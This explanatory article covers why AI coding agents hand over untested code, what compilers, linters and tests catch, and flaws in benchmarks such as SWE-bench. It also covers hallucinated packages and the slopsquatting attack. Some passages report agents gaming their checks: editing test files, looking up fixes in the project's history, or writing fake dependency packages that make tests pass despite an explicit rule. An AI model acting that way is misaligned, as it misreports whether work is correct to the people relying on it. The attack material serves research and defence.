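# How reliable is AI-generated code, and why coding agents skip compilation, linting and tests unless told to

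## What compilers, linters and tests can and cannot catch

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it reports a task done. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A programmer types a request, such as "fix the login bug", and gets back changed source files with a short message about what the agent did. Earlier code generators only produced text, so the user was usually the first to run the code. An agent can run the code itself, but it may also hand over the work without running it.

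Compilers and type checkers look for code that cannot work, linters flag code that looks suspicious, and tests run the code and compare the results with the expected ones. Each catches some mistakes and misses others. There are therefore three separate questions: whether an agent ran a check, whether that check could have caught the mistake, and whether the code is correct.

### One run of an agent

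A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, the harness, gives it tools, a system prompt and rules for when a run ends. The programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work* how the model uses tools. The harness gives the model a list of tools, such as one that runs terminal commands. The model writes a request for a tool in an agreed format, and the harness extracts the request, executes it and adds the result to the conversation. The harness then sends the whole conversation back to the model, because the model keeps no memory between calls.

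The model also receives instructions as text. The default prompt is the system prompt that a vendor ships with its agent, and it applies unless the user changes it. The OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that Codex comes with this prompt, but a user can point it to a different file. A context file is a file of standing instructions in a repository (the folder that holds a project's code), which the agent reads at the start. Claude Code reads these instructions from CLAUDE.md, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Many other agents read AGENTS.md, a format used by over 60,000 open-source projects, according to its website, *AGENTS.md*. The sample file there contains the project's test and lint commands and an instruction to add tests "even if nobody asked".

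Anthropic also documents a complete run, turn by turn, for the request to fix the failing tests of a file named auth.ts:

1. The model asks for the test command. The harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures.
2. The model asks to read auth.ts and the file that contains its tests.
3. The model edits auth.ts and runs the tests again. All three pass.
4. The model replies with text only, to the effect that the bug is gone and the tests pass.

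An agent's trajectory, the recorded sequence of messages, commands and outputs, ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. Codex follows the same rule. The rule doesn't require a test, so an agent that edited auth.ts and then wrote "Fixed" without running a test would finish in the same way. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says that, for an ordinary request, Claude stops when it judges that it has completed the task. Unless the harness has a stricter rule, whether the agent tests its code depends on the model and its instructions.

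### Six faults in one function

Suppose a shop gives members 10% off and charges 5 euros for shipping unless the customer pays 50 euros or more for the goods. An agent writes a Python function that takes a price in cents and returns the total.

```python
import eurocart

def order_total(price: int, member: bool) -> int
    discounted = eurocart.percent_off(price, 10) if member else price
    shipping = 0
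    if price <= 5000:
        shipping = "500"
    return price + shipping
```

The function contains six faults. The table shows what Python, the type checker mypy, the linter Ruff and the testing tool pytest report as somebody fixes the faults one at a time, in order.

| Fault | Check that exposes it | Report |
|---|---|---|
| No colon at the end of the `def` line | Parser | `SyntaxError: expected ':'` |
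| The library eurocart does not exist | Import | `ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'eurocart'` |
| The shipping charge is text, not a number | Type checker | `Incompatible types in assignment (expression has type "str", variable has type "int")` |
| The function computes the discount but never applies it | Linter | ``Local variable `discounted` is assigned to but never used`` |
| An order of exactly 50 euros pays for shipping | Unit test | `assert 5500 == 5000` |
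| Free shipping depends on the price before the discount | None | All checks pass |

Python's parser works out the grammatical structure of a file before any of the code runs, so a single missing colon stops the whole file from running. The University of Cape Town's course notes, *Errors and exceptions*, liken such syntax errors to spelling or grammar mistakes in English. Python prints the offending line with an arrow, but the arrow does not always mark the place that needs fixing, according to the Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions*.

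Once the colon is there, Python executes the file from the top and fails at the import. Language models invent libraries, and a library that did not exist when the model generated the code is called a hallucinated package. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that these inventions do little harm because the first run exposes them, and that the real risk is mistakes that neither the compiler nor the interpreter catches. This holds for an invented function, but it holds for an invented package only as long as nobody has published something under the same name, because an import check confirms only that a package is present, not what it contains.

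Replacing the eurocart call with plain arithmetic (`price * 90 // 100`) lets the file load. A type check examines, without running the program, whether the code uses values in ways their declared types allow. Here it finds the text `"500"` in a variable that holds numbers. Running the function might not have revealed this error, because an order of 20 euros crashes but an order of 80 euros skips the faulty line and returns a number.

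Linting automatically scans source code for likely errors and breaches of style, again without running it. The linter's warning about `discounted` looks like a matter of tidiness, but its cause is a bug in the last line, which returns `price + shipping`, so members pay full price. An agent that deletes the variable will clear the warning, but members will still pay full price.

None of these checks involves the shop's rule, but a unit test does. It runs one piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The comparison `price <= 5000` should be `price < 5000`, so a test with an order of exactly 5,000 cents (50 euros) fails. Tests with orders of 40 and 60 euros would pass despite the fault. Many projects also have a continuous integration (CI) server, which builds and tests every proposed change automatically. This ensures that the tests run, but they still try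 the same inputs.

After five repairs the function looks like this, and the agent has written three tests for it.

```python
def order_total(price: int, member: bool) -> int:
    discounted = price * 90 // 100 if member else price
    shipping = 0
    if price < 5000:
        shipping = 500
    return discounted + shipping

def test_order_total():
    assert order_total(4000, False) == 4500
    assert order_total(5000, False) == 5000
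    assert order_total(5200, True) == 4680
```

Everything passes, but the third test is wrong. A member who orders goods for 52 euros pays 46.80 for them, which is less than 50, so shipping applies and the total should be 51.80. The agent took "50 euros or more" to mean the list price and wrote both the function and the test on that reading, so the two agree. More tests from the same agent would not help much, since each would repeat the misunderstanding. Catching the mistake takes someone who goes back to the shop's rule, or a test by someone who read the rule differently.

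Misreadings in real projects are harder to judge because the requirement itself is often incomplete. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 82,579 changes that coding agents had proposed for 619 software issues, and used each project's official tests to sort them into correct and incorrect. Agents then wrote their own tests for the same issues, and these were run against every change. One issue concerned Caddy, a web server that failed to start when a setting called `default_bind` listed several network addresses. A test by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the broken code and passed on the developers' fix, which is the usual sign of a sound test. But it also required an error when the setting was empty, which was not part of the issue, so it rejected a correct change. It also accepted a change that the official tests reject because of the order of the addresses. The issue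 doesn't specify an order, so it is hard to say that the agent's test was wrong and the official ones right.

Over all 619 issues, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the incorrect changes on average but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the figures were 85.9% and 66.8%. The best agent's tests recognized the developers' fix and judged every other change correctly on just 9.2% of issues. That is a strict standard, since each issue had about 133 changes on average, and Lu and colleagues had also removed the issues that agents found easy to reproduce. The averages are a better guide to how far a single test run can be trusted. Agents' tests can let mistakes through, and they can also reject correct code, which can lead an agent to "repair" it.

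Some test files can hardly fail, even when the code is wrong. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined test files that five models wrote while working on real issues. They found more statements that print a value than assertions, which stop the program if a value differs from the expected one. Printing can be a sensible way to explore unfamiliar code, but during an agent's run it leaves the model that wrote the code to judge whether the output is correct.

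### Why unrun Python looks finished for longer

The programming language determines how many of the six faults survive without a deliberate check. In Java, Go or Rust, a compiler translates the whole program before any of it runs. Programmers call this step, together with assembling the program's dependencies into something that can run, a build. A build fails on a grammatical error, a missing library, or text in a variable meant for numbers. Go's compiler also rejects unused local variables. A Go version of the shop's function therefore could not run until someone had dealt with four of the six faults. The build would not catch the boundary mistake or the misread rule.

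Python checks a file's syntax when it loads the file, but it checks nearly everything else only when it runs the relevant line. A call to a nonexistent method or a failing import inside a function can therefore go unnoticed for months if nothing runs that line. JavaScript behaves in much the same way. Python type checkers can catch some of the errors a compiler would, but a project has to adopt one, and it can do little with functions that lack type annotations.

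An agent that hands over Python without running it has skipped the step that would have exposed most of the mechanical mistakes, and the file gives no sign of that. Willison observes that generated code tends to have good variable names and convincing comments whether or not it works. He also writes, in *First run the tests*, that it is "pure luck" if code that nobody has ever executed works in production. In a compiled language, the build can expose mechanical mistakes before the code runs, provided the agent or someone else starts it.

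### Grading with hidden tests

Comparing agents requires a way to grade their work that doesn't rely on their own tests. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, use hidden tests that the agents never see. SWE-bench Verified became a standard benchmark after its release in August 2024. It contains 500 real issues from GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code.

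OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) sets out how the grading works. Each task starts from an issue, usually a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A developer once resolved that issue with a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase that maintainers review and then merge or reject, and the pull request included tests. The benchmark presents the project as it stood before the fix. The agent gets the code and the text of the issue, and makes its change. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests on the result:

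- Issue-specific tests fail on the old code and pass once the developer's fix is in. They show whether the agent solved the problem.
- Regression tests pass both before and after the developer's fix. They show whether the agent broke something else; a test that passed before a change and fails after it is itself known as a regression.

The agent's change counts as a solution only if every test in both groups passes. In one task, a function in the algebra library SymPy crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the hidden test checks that this input now gives the right expression. In a silent miss, the agent's final message reports success, but the submission fails the hidden tests for that request, and only those tests reveal the failure.

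Hidden tests have an advantage over the agent's own because people who knew the project wrote them for a fix that maintainers accepted, and the agent could not shape them to fit its code. They still have the same weaknesses as the shop's tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request touched, and *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that these need not cover everything an agent's change can affect. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues used a language model to write stronger tests, which rejected 19.78% of 11,041 changes by leading agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified. In one case, Django, a web framework, had to give a database password to another program as text. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 changes that left out the conversion passed. Some of the rejections may be unfair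 because a model wrote the stronger tests, although Yu and colleagues added a step to loosen tests that were tied too closely to the developers' fix.

OpenAI had also worried from the start that tests would fail correct code, so it had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks before it chose the 500. Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that, of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Some tests called a function by a name that the issue never mentioned, so any solution that used another name failed. These tasks were the most likely to be faulty, so the share for all 500 must be lower. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from their training data. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench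 Pro.

OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws its recommendation of the benchmark. In one task, the instructions show a line of text that begins with one space, but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly fails. Another audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, mostly found tests that were too lenient. For example, one task asks for a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its hidden tests supply one.

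## Why early systems handed over code they had never run

Early code generators could not run code. In 2021, OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model that received the beginning of a Python file and continued it. A version of this model powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code inside a programmer's editor. The 2021 model had no tools, unlike the coding agent that OpenAI later also named Codex.

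### One answer or a hundred

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because the model's training data already contained solutions to many published ones. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and has an average of 7.7 unit tests. The largest Codex model was right nine times out of ten on an easy problem, adding 1 to every number in a list, but only one time in 200 on a hard one, undoing a scrambling of letters in groups of three.

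The team scored the model with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers to a problem passes all its tests. Generating exactly k answers and looking for a success would give a noisy estimate. The team therefore generated n = 200 answers per problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, so the fraction is the chance that k answers drawn at random from the n are all wrong. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. Suppose a model writes 10 answers to a problem and 2 of them pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 8/10, or 20%. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to draw five answers, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so the result is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The simpler calculation 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ gives 67%, and on average it underestimates the true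 value.

The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one answer per problem and 70.2% with 100. It could often write a correct program within 100 attempts, but the correct one still had to be identified. Pass@k relies on tests for this, but a programmer writing a new function usually has no tests for it yet and wants to see one suggestion.

Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the answer to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, without running any code. For a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions, this raised the share of solved problems from 37.7% to 44.5%. Choosing with the tests raised it to 77.5%. The 33-point gap is a rough upper limit on how much the model lost because it could not run code, since the same tests both chose and graded the answer.

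The researchers did run all this code, in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with a firewall, since generated programs are often wrong and can do damage. But they never gave the results back to the model. They also stopped generation as soon as the model started a new line with `def`, `if` or `print`, because it would otherwise have gone on to write more functions. This rule would also have cut off a test function or a printed example.

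In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023), a model wrote a program, received the unit test results, and revised its code. Where no tests existed, the model explained its program line by line, as some programmers do in rubber duck debugging, and this also helped. But a fixed procedure still determined when to run the code, and the model only reacted to the results.

### SWE-agent and the edits it refused

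Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, let the model run commands itself. Their agent used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to work on SWE-bench, the larger collection from which OpenAI later selected SWE-bench Verified. They argue that the ordinary Linux terminal, made for people, suits language models badly. Changing a few lines of a file takes awkward commands, and the terminal prints nothing if the change breaks the file. They therefore gave the model an edit command with a linter built in:

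1. The model names a range of lines and the text that should replace them.
2. The harness makes the change and runs the linter flake8 on the file. It looks for only eight kinds of error, mainly broken syntax, wrong indentation and undefined names.
3. If flake8 finds none of these, the change stays and the model sees the new version.
4. If flake8 finds one, the harness undoes the change. It then shows the model the error, the rejected version and the original code, and asks for another attempt.

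In one run, the model removed a parameter from the first line of a function while the rest of the function still used it. Flake8 reported an undefined name, and the harness rejected the edit. This rule also makes it harder to remove a parameter intentionally, because the model must delete every use of it first or make all the changes in one edit.

Yang and colleagues removed parts of the interface to measure what each contributed, repeating the test on SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks. The full agent solved 18.0% of them, compared with 15.0% without the linter and 10.3% without the edit command. The agent solved nine more tasks with the linter than without it. This is a small difference given that the tasks it solved changed considerably from one run to the next, although the average stayed fairly stable.

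There is still good reason to expect a real effect from the linter. More than half of the agent's runs on the full benchmark (51.7%) contained at least one rejected edit. An edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failure. Even with the linter, series of failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the unsolved tasks on SWE-bench Lite. About half of the unsolved tasks (52.0%) failed because the code was wrong or too narrow, which a linter cannot detect. In the shop's function, SWE-agent's linter would have rejected the missing colon and accepted the other five faults.

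SWE-agent could also run programs, and it often did. From the fifth turn onward, its most frequent actions were editing a file and running Python. The model may have copied this pattern from its prompt, which included advice on strategy and usually a complete example of a successful run. The harness linted every edit but did not require a test run before the model submitted its work.

Later models have scored much higher. By 2024 the best published result on HumanEval was 94.4%. On SWE-bench Verified, an open model described in Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) solved 42.2% of the tasks on the first attempt, and *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reached 70.4% with an open model of 35 billion parameters. SWE-agent's 18.0% was on SWE-bench Lite, which has a different set of tasks, so the comparison is only approximate.

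### Seven possible causes

There are seven plausible causes of unrun code, and only the lack of tools is fully documented.

**No way to run code (documented).** The first Codex, like any chatbot without tools, could only produce text. No instruction could have made these systems run a test.

**Training on finished code (the training is documented, its effect conjectured).** Codex was trained on 159 GB of Python files from GitHub. Such files include tests, so a model can learn to write tests, but they don't show a developer running them, reading an error and trying again. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, gives an idea of how much work leaves no trace in a repository. Across 29,260 trajectories of agents working for a single developer, 25.8% of the lines of code they wrote belonged to small programs that they ran once and never saved. A model trained only on saved files would be unlikely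 to follow a finished function with a test run. This is plausible, but showing it would require a comparison of training data.

One possible cause, partly documented, is that models take requests literally. "Write the feature" does not mention tests, so a model may deliver the feature and stop. The best evidence concerns a prompt that did mention tests. In *DeepSWE*, a talk about a benchmark by the company Datacurve (unrelated to Together AI's model of the same name), Shi (2026) noted that agents in SWE-bench Pro are told that the tests are taken care of and that they need not write any. According to Shi, this line kept even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 from verifying their work.

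Datacurve's own benchmark doesn't mention writing tests. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 still wrote them in most runs, but Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much less often. Either a literal reading of the instructions or weaker training could explain the Gemini results. The talk gave no exact counts.

**Unknown build commands (conjectured).** Every project has its own way of starting the tests, and an agent that cannot find it may give up. This is one reason to list the commands in a context file. Training may not help much, because a model can learn to run tests in an environment that is already set up without learning how to set one up. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, created 5,545 training tasks from open-source projects and installed each project's dependencies and build tools before the model started.

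**Commands that need approval (conjectured).** Some harnesses ask the user before they run a command. If the user is away or says no, the agent may finish without running the test. Restrictions on what an agent may do can also rule out some tests. When OpenAI launched its Codex agent in May 2025, each task ran in its own cloud container without internet access, according to a safety document (OpenAI, 2025). In June, OpenAI described an option to turn on internet access, partly to "run tests that need external resources", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Codex Agent Codes, Fixes Bugs, and Writes Tests for 'Legitimate Tasks'*.

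**Prompts that ask for brevity and restraint (conjectured).** An agent told to keep its answers short and do only what the user asked might treat running tests as unwanted extra work. But pressure to be brief does not always have this effect. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its model Composer to work fast, use tools efficiently and avoid unnecessary responses. Cursor's *Composer* reports that the model still learned to write and run unit tests. Prompt instructions may affect a model differently from training rewards, so this result does not show whether such prompts discourage testing.

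**Slow test suites (documented delays, conjectured effect).** Du and colleagues timed the final grading of 3,699 training runs, which consists mostly of running a project's tests. The median was 4 seconds, but the slowest 1% took more than 15 minutes. Time is a poor reason to skip the tests for most tasks, but training may discourage agents from waiting for the slow ones. Together AI ignored attempts in which the model took more than 20 minutes to produce its answer, so an agent that spent that time waiting for a test suite would have learned nothing from the attempt.

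### How training with execution changed the habit

Reinforcement learning can supply the experience that is missing from GitHub files. The model attempts the same task several times in a container where it can run commands. Each attempt receives a reward of 1 if it passes all the hidden tests and 0 otherwise. Training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely and those from failed attempts less likely. If all attempts at a task succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from it. The reward does not depend on whether the model tested its work, but if attempts in which it does so succeed more often, it will learn to test more.

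Together AI trained its model DeepSWE-Preview using only this method. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42% in 200 training steps. The team noticed that the model had started to try unusual inputs after a fix and to look for the project's existing tests, although nobody had rewarded it for either. The team gave examples but didn't report how often the model did these things.

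The choice of which attempts to train on may have contributed. An agent sometimes makes a correct change by chance, doesn't notice, and keeps editing until it runs out of time or steps. The team excluded such attempts from training, so an agent could earn a reward only by deliberately submitting its work. The team believes this encourages an agent to test until it can be confident in the result.

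Companies that sell agents describe a similar development, also without figures. Cursor writes that during reinforcement learning, Composer learned "on its own" to test code and fix linter errors. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* says Codex's first model, codex-1, learned from real coding tasks and can rerun tests until they pass.

Du and colleagues did count. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,699 tasks and compared 420 trajectories from the start of training with 420 from the end:

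| Behavior | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Rereads a file after editing it | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Runs the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Reproduces the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Solves the task despite a failed command along the way | 63.9% | 66.8% |

The model checked its work more often, but it hardly got better at recovering from errors. It already ran the tests in 85% of cases before this training began, so most of the habit came from elsewhere, probably from its developers' earlier training. The figures come from a single training run and do not show whether the extra checks caused the higher scores.

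Ye and colleagues come closer to answering that question. They trained MiMo-V2.5, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, and counted how many different checks it ran after its last edit. Earlier checks cannot reveal a mistake in that edit. The average rose from 2.03 to 2.53 checks during training. They then compared attempts at the same task by the same version of the model. Attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than the others (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6). Since the task was the same, its difficulty cannot explain the difference. But part of the gap could arise because an attempt that is already going well leaves more room for checks.

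The habit carried over only partly to other work. On SWE-bench Pro, the average number of different checks after the last edit rose from 0.80 to 0.96, still less than one per task. The line about tests in that benchmark's instructions may have kept the number low. But the number was similarly low on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild entire programs (0.93 before training and 0.99 after), so if ProgramBench's instructions have no such line, the line can't be the whole explanation.

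Rewarding agents for passing tests can also teach them to pass without solving the task. Du and colleagues found agents editing the test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%, and looking up the fix in the project's history at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%. To prevent this, they hid the history and kept the grading tests out of the container until the agent had finished.

By 2026, experienced users expected agents to test their code. Willison writes that agents are "already biased towards testing", and that an agent will almost certainly test its own changes if the project already has tests. He still begins each session on such a project with a prompt like "First run the tests", because the agent then has to find out how to run them, which makes it much more likely to run them again later. This depends on the project having tests. Monperrus gave agents standing instructions to write tests,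 and 20.8% of the lines of code they saved were test code. Yet 33 of the 41 repositories that agents had written entirely by themselves had no test suite.

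## Packages that do not exist: the 2024 and 2026 measurements

The largest studies of hallucinated packages tested models that answered without running their code, so the models could not detect failed imports. The results measure how often models invent packages, not how often agents include them in the code they deliver. Invented packages are also a security problem because an attacker can publish malware under their names.

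### How a model comes to name a missing package

Programmers download most Python packages from a public registry named PyPI, and most JavaScript packages from npm. The command `pip install requests` downloads the PyPI package named `requests`. A model without tools writes such a command by predicting likely text, without looking the name up, so it can produce a name that fits the usual pattern but that nobody has published.

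Some invented names recombine parts of real ones. The security company Aikido attributes the invented name react-codeshift to a model combining the names of two real npm packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gives the example of Claude Haiku 4.5 importing `@opentelemetry/auto`, which is not among the 170 npm packages whose names begin with `@opentelemetry/`.

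Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, compared 76,489 Python package names that language models had invented with the names of real packages. Only 13.4% were within two characters of an existing name, so most were not simple misspellings. Another 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages. Almost none were the names of packages that had since disappeared from PyPI.

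Models also repeat many of the package names they invent. The team took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and gave each one to the model ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%.

### Slopsquatting

This repetition makes an attack possible. The attacker asks a model many programming questions, collects the names of suggested packages that do not exist, and publishes malicious packages under those names. When the model later suggests one of them to a programmer, the install command downloads the attacker's code. A package can run code during installation, so the attack can succeed before the program imports anything. Publishing requires only an email address, and neither registry reviews first uploads. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) credits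 Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining "slopsquatting" in 2025, from "AI slop" and "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspelled names.

Agents do try to install such packages. In January 2026 a researcher at Aikido registered the package name react-codeshift before an attacker could. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, reports that 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for agents to install it, and that the empty package soon had downloads, some of them from agents. The name first appeared in a set of 47 model-written skill files, which are instructions that agents load for particular tasks. People then copied the files without checking them, so the agents that tried to install the package were following written instructions rather than making up the name themselves.

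### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024, using 19,200 prompts for each programming language. About half the prompts were questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. All 16 models answered the Python prompts and 14 answered the JavaScript ones, which gave 576,000 code samples.

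An import line may not show which package a sample needs, because it names a module, and the package that contains the module can have a different name. For example, `import cv2` requires the package opencv-python. The team therefore collected names from install commands and asked each model for two lists, one of the packages its code required and one of packages useful for the task. They then compared all the names with complete lists of PyPI and npm packages from January 2024.

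Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, 3.59% for Python and 4.00% for JavaScript, compared with 26% and 36% for CodeLlama 7B.

Most of these names came from the lists, where the instructions told the model to begin its answer with a package name. That could have led a model to name a package when none was needed. It seems to have made little difference for GPT-4 Turbo in Python, since 3.77% of the packages in its own install commands also did not exist.

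### The 2026 replication

In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. He took package names from the install commands and import lines, and in November he checked them against the live registries:

1. He removed names that were not packages, such as file paths and built-in modules. He also removed import names that belong to a real package with a different name.
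2. He looked up every remaining name in two ways, and repeated both lookups at least 12 hours later. A name counted as missing only if none of the four lookups found it.
3. If a package existed, he compared its creation date with the time of the model's answer. A package created after the answer still counted as hallucinated.

The dates matter because an old list of packages makes newer ones look invented, and a lookup without dates misses invented names that somebody has since registered. Of the 2,464 names Churilov looked up, 161 already existed when the model used them and 25 were registered later.

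| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package | Answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The models invented 3.6–5.0% of the packages they mentioned, but only 2.2–3.4% of their answers contained an invented package. The rate per answer is lower because it also counts answers that mention no package. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, mentioned packages about 30,000 times in 39,969 answers. Of those mentions, 1,098 were of invented packages, and they appeared in roughly 935 answers. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per answer, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts.

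Only the share of mentions can be compared with the 2024 results, and by that measure the best commercial models have barely changed. GPT-4 Turbo's combined rate for both languages was about 3.8%. The comparison is rough because Churilov took package names from code, while Spracklen and colleagues took most of theirs from lists.

The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, improved much more and is level with its commercial rivals. Small open models probably have not caught up. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters.

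All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one could reach customers of the four companies behind the models. Attackers can't register some of the names, including four that begin with `@ember/`, a prefix reserved for the organization behind the web framework Ember.

People rarely register invented package names. Within about six months, they had registered 25 of 2,282 names, or 1.1%. At least one of the new packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers also register names to keep attackers from using them.

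The list of shared names became public by mistake in April, so Churilov could test whether publication attracts attackers. One of the 104 published names was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 others. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malware, which the registries had found and removed. Some of those attackers may have chosen the names to exploit typing errors rather than models' suggestions.

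The experiment provides only limited evidence about current agents. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would lower the rates. Each model gave one answer per prompt and could not run the code. GPT-5.4-mini used minimal reasoning, and the Claude models did not use extended thinking. All four companies now have newer models.

### Ordinary and unusual requests

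The rate of invented packages depends heavily on what the user asks for. In Churilov's data, models invented 2.3–3.1% of packages when answering Stack Overflow questions and 4.8–5.4% when answering prompts based on package descriptions. Hillah and colleagues gave six models 189 tasks that mostly called for well-known libraries, and the rate was close to zero. One of the six, Claude Sonnet 4.6, invented 4.09% of its packages in Churilov's test.

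A request that already contains an invented name is much riskier. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked 17 open models without tools to use packages that do not exist. The models accepted 94% of the requests for npm packages and 63% of those for Python modules, but only 14% of those with misspelled names of real packages. Even the largest models accepted 87% of the invented npm packages, and one of them described a nonexistent package for cleaning up HTML from users as a Microsoft library. A wrong name in a skill file or context file puts an agent in a similar position, except that the agent can look the name up.

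### When the model gets feedback

None of these studies measures how often an agent that can run code hands over a program with a hallucinated package. Churilov explicitly excludes agents. Two smaller experiments suggest what feedback can do.

*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a program that connects a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to a live PyPI lookup and a classifier that judges whether an existing package looks suspicious. If either check flagged a package, the program asked the model again, and if the second answer also failed, it passed the request to the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Of 300 prompts, 228 (76%) led to acceptable code: 186 on the first attempt, 28 after a retry and 14 after the switch to the larger model.

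Checking brought a modest gain, but over a third of the prompts were deliberate traps. The retries also raised the temperature, which makes the output more random, and Spracklen and colleagues had found that models invent more packages at higher temperatures. An agent that reads an error message and searches for a real library might do better.

Feedback can also lead an agent to hide the problem. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, asked agents to set up projects that needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake version of the package or changed the tests. With both Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, the tests passed in all 16 runs.

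In SetupX, an existing harness, 15 of 24 runs with Qwen3.5-Plus ended in cheating despite a rule against fake packages. One agent acknowledged the rule but said it was only "providing the missing dependency that the project requires". Matter's own harness reduced cheating to 0 of 16 runs for both models by combining an explicit rule with a tool that let the agent report the problem and end the run.

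The packages in this experiment were private rather than hallucinated, which changes what counts as a good repair. If a library never existed, an agent can legitimately replace it with a real one or a few lines of new code, as with the arithmetic that replaced eurocart in the shop's function. But an agent could also write a fake eurocart that returns whatever the tests expect, which would remove the import error while customers still paid the wrong price.

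### What each check exposes

The value of a check depends on whether somebody has already published the invented name.

| Check | Nobody has published the name | An attacker has published it |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | The import fails | The import fails until someone installs the package, and can then succeed |
| Installing the package | The installation fails | The installation succeeds and may run the attacker's code |
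| Looking up the name in the registry | No such package | The package exists |
| Searching a database of known malware | No entry | A warning, but only once someone has identified the malware |
| Examining the package's age and publisher | Nothing to examine | The package may look suspicious |

Once an attacker has registered the name of a nonexistent package, the obvious fix for a failed import, installing the missing package, starts the attack. If the malicious package also provides the functions that the program calls, the unit tests can pass too.

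Looking up a package in the registry before installing it does not prevent slopsquatting either. Spracklen and colleagues reject this defense because an attacker can get onto the list of valid packages by publishing one. They consider a list of packages known to be good more effective, but somebody has to keep it up to date.

Hillah and colleagues tried to detect suspicious packages that do exist. Their program flags a package if, for example, it is less than 180 days old and lists no author. It raised ten warnings that a plain lookup would have missed, all about two real PyPI packages. There is no evidence that either is malicious, and many legitimate new projects look the same. Half of the packages that Raj and Sahu flagged also existed on PyPI. They included `skimage`, the import name of the well-known package scikit-image, so a flag alone does not show that a package is dangerous. It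 is a reason for a person to check the package before the agent installs it.

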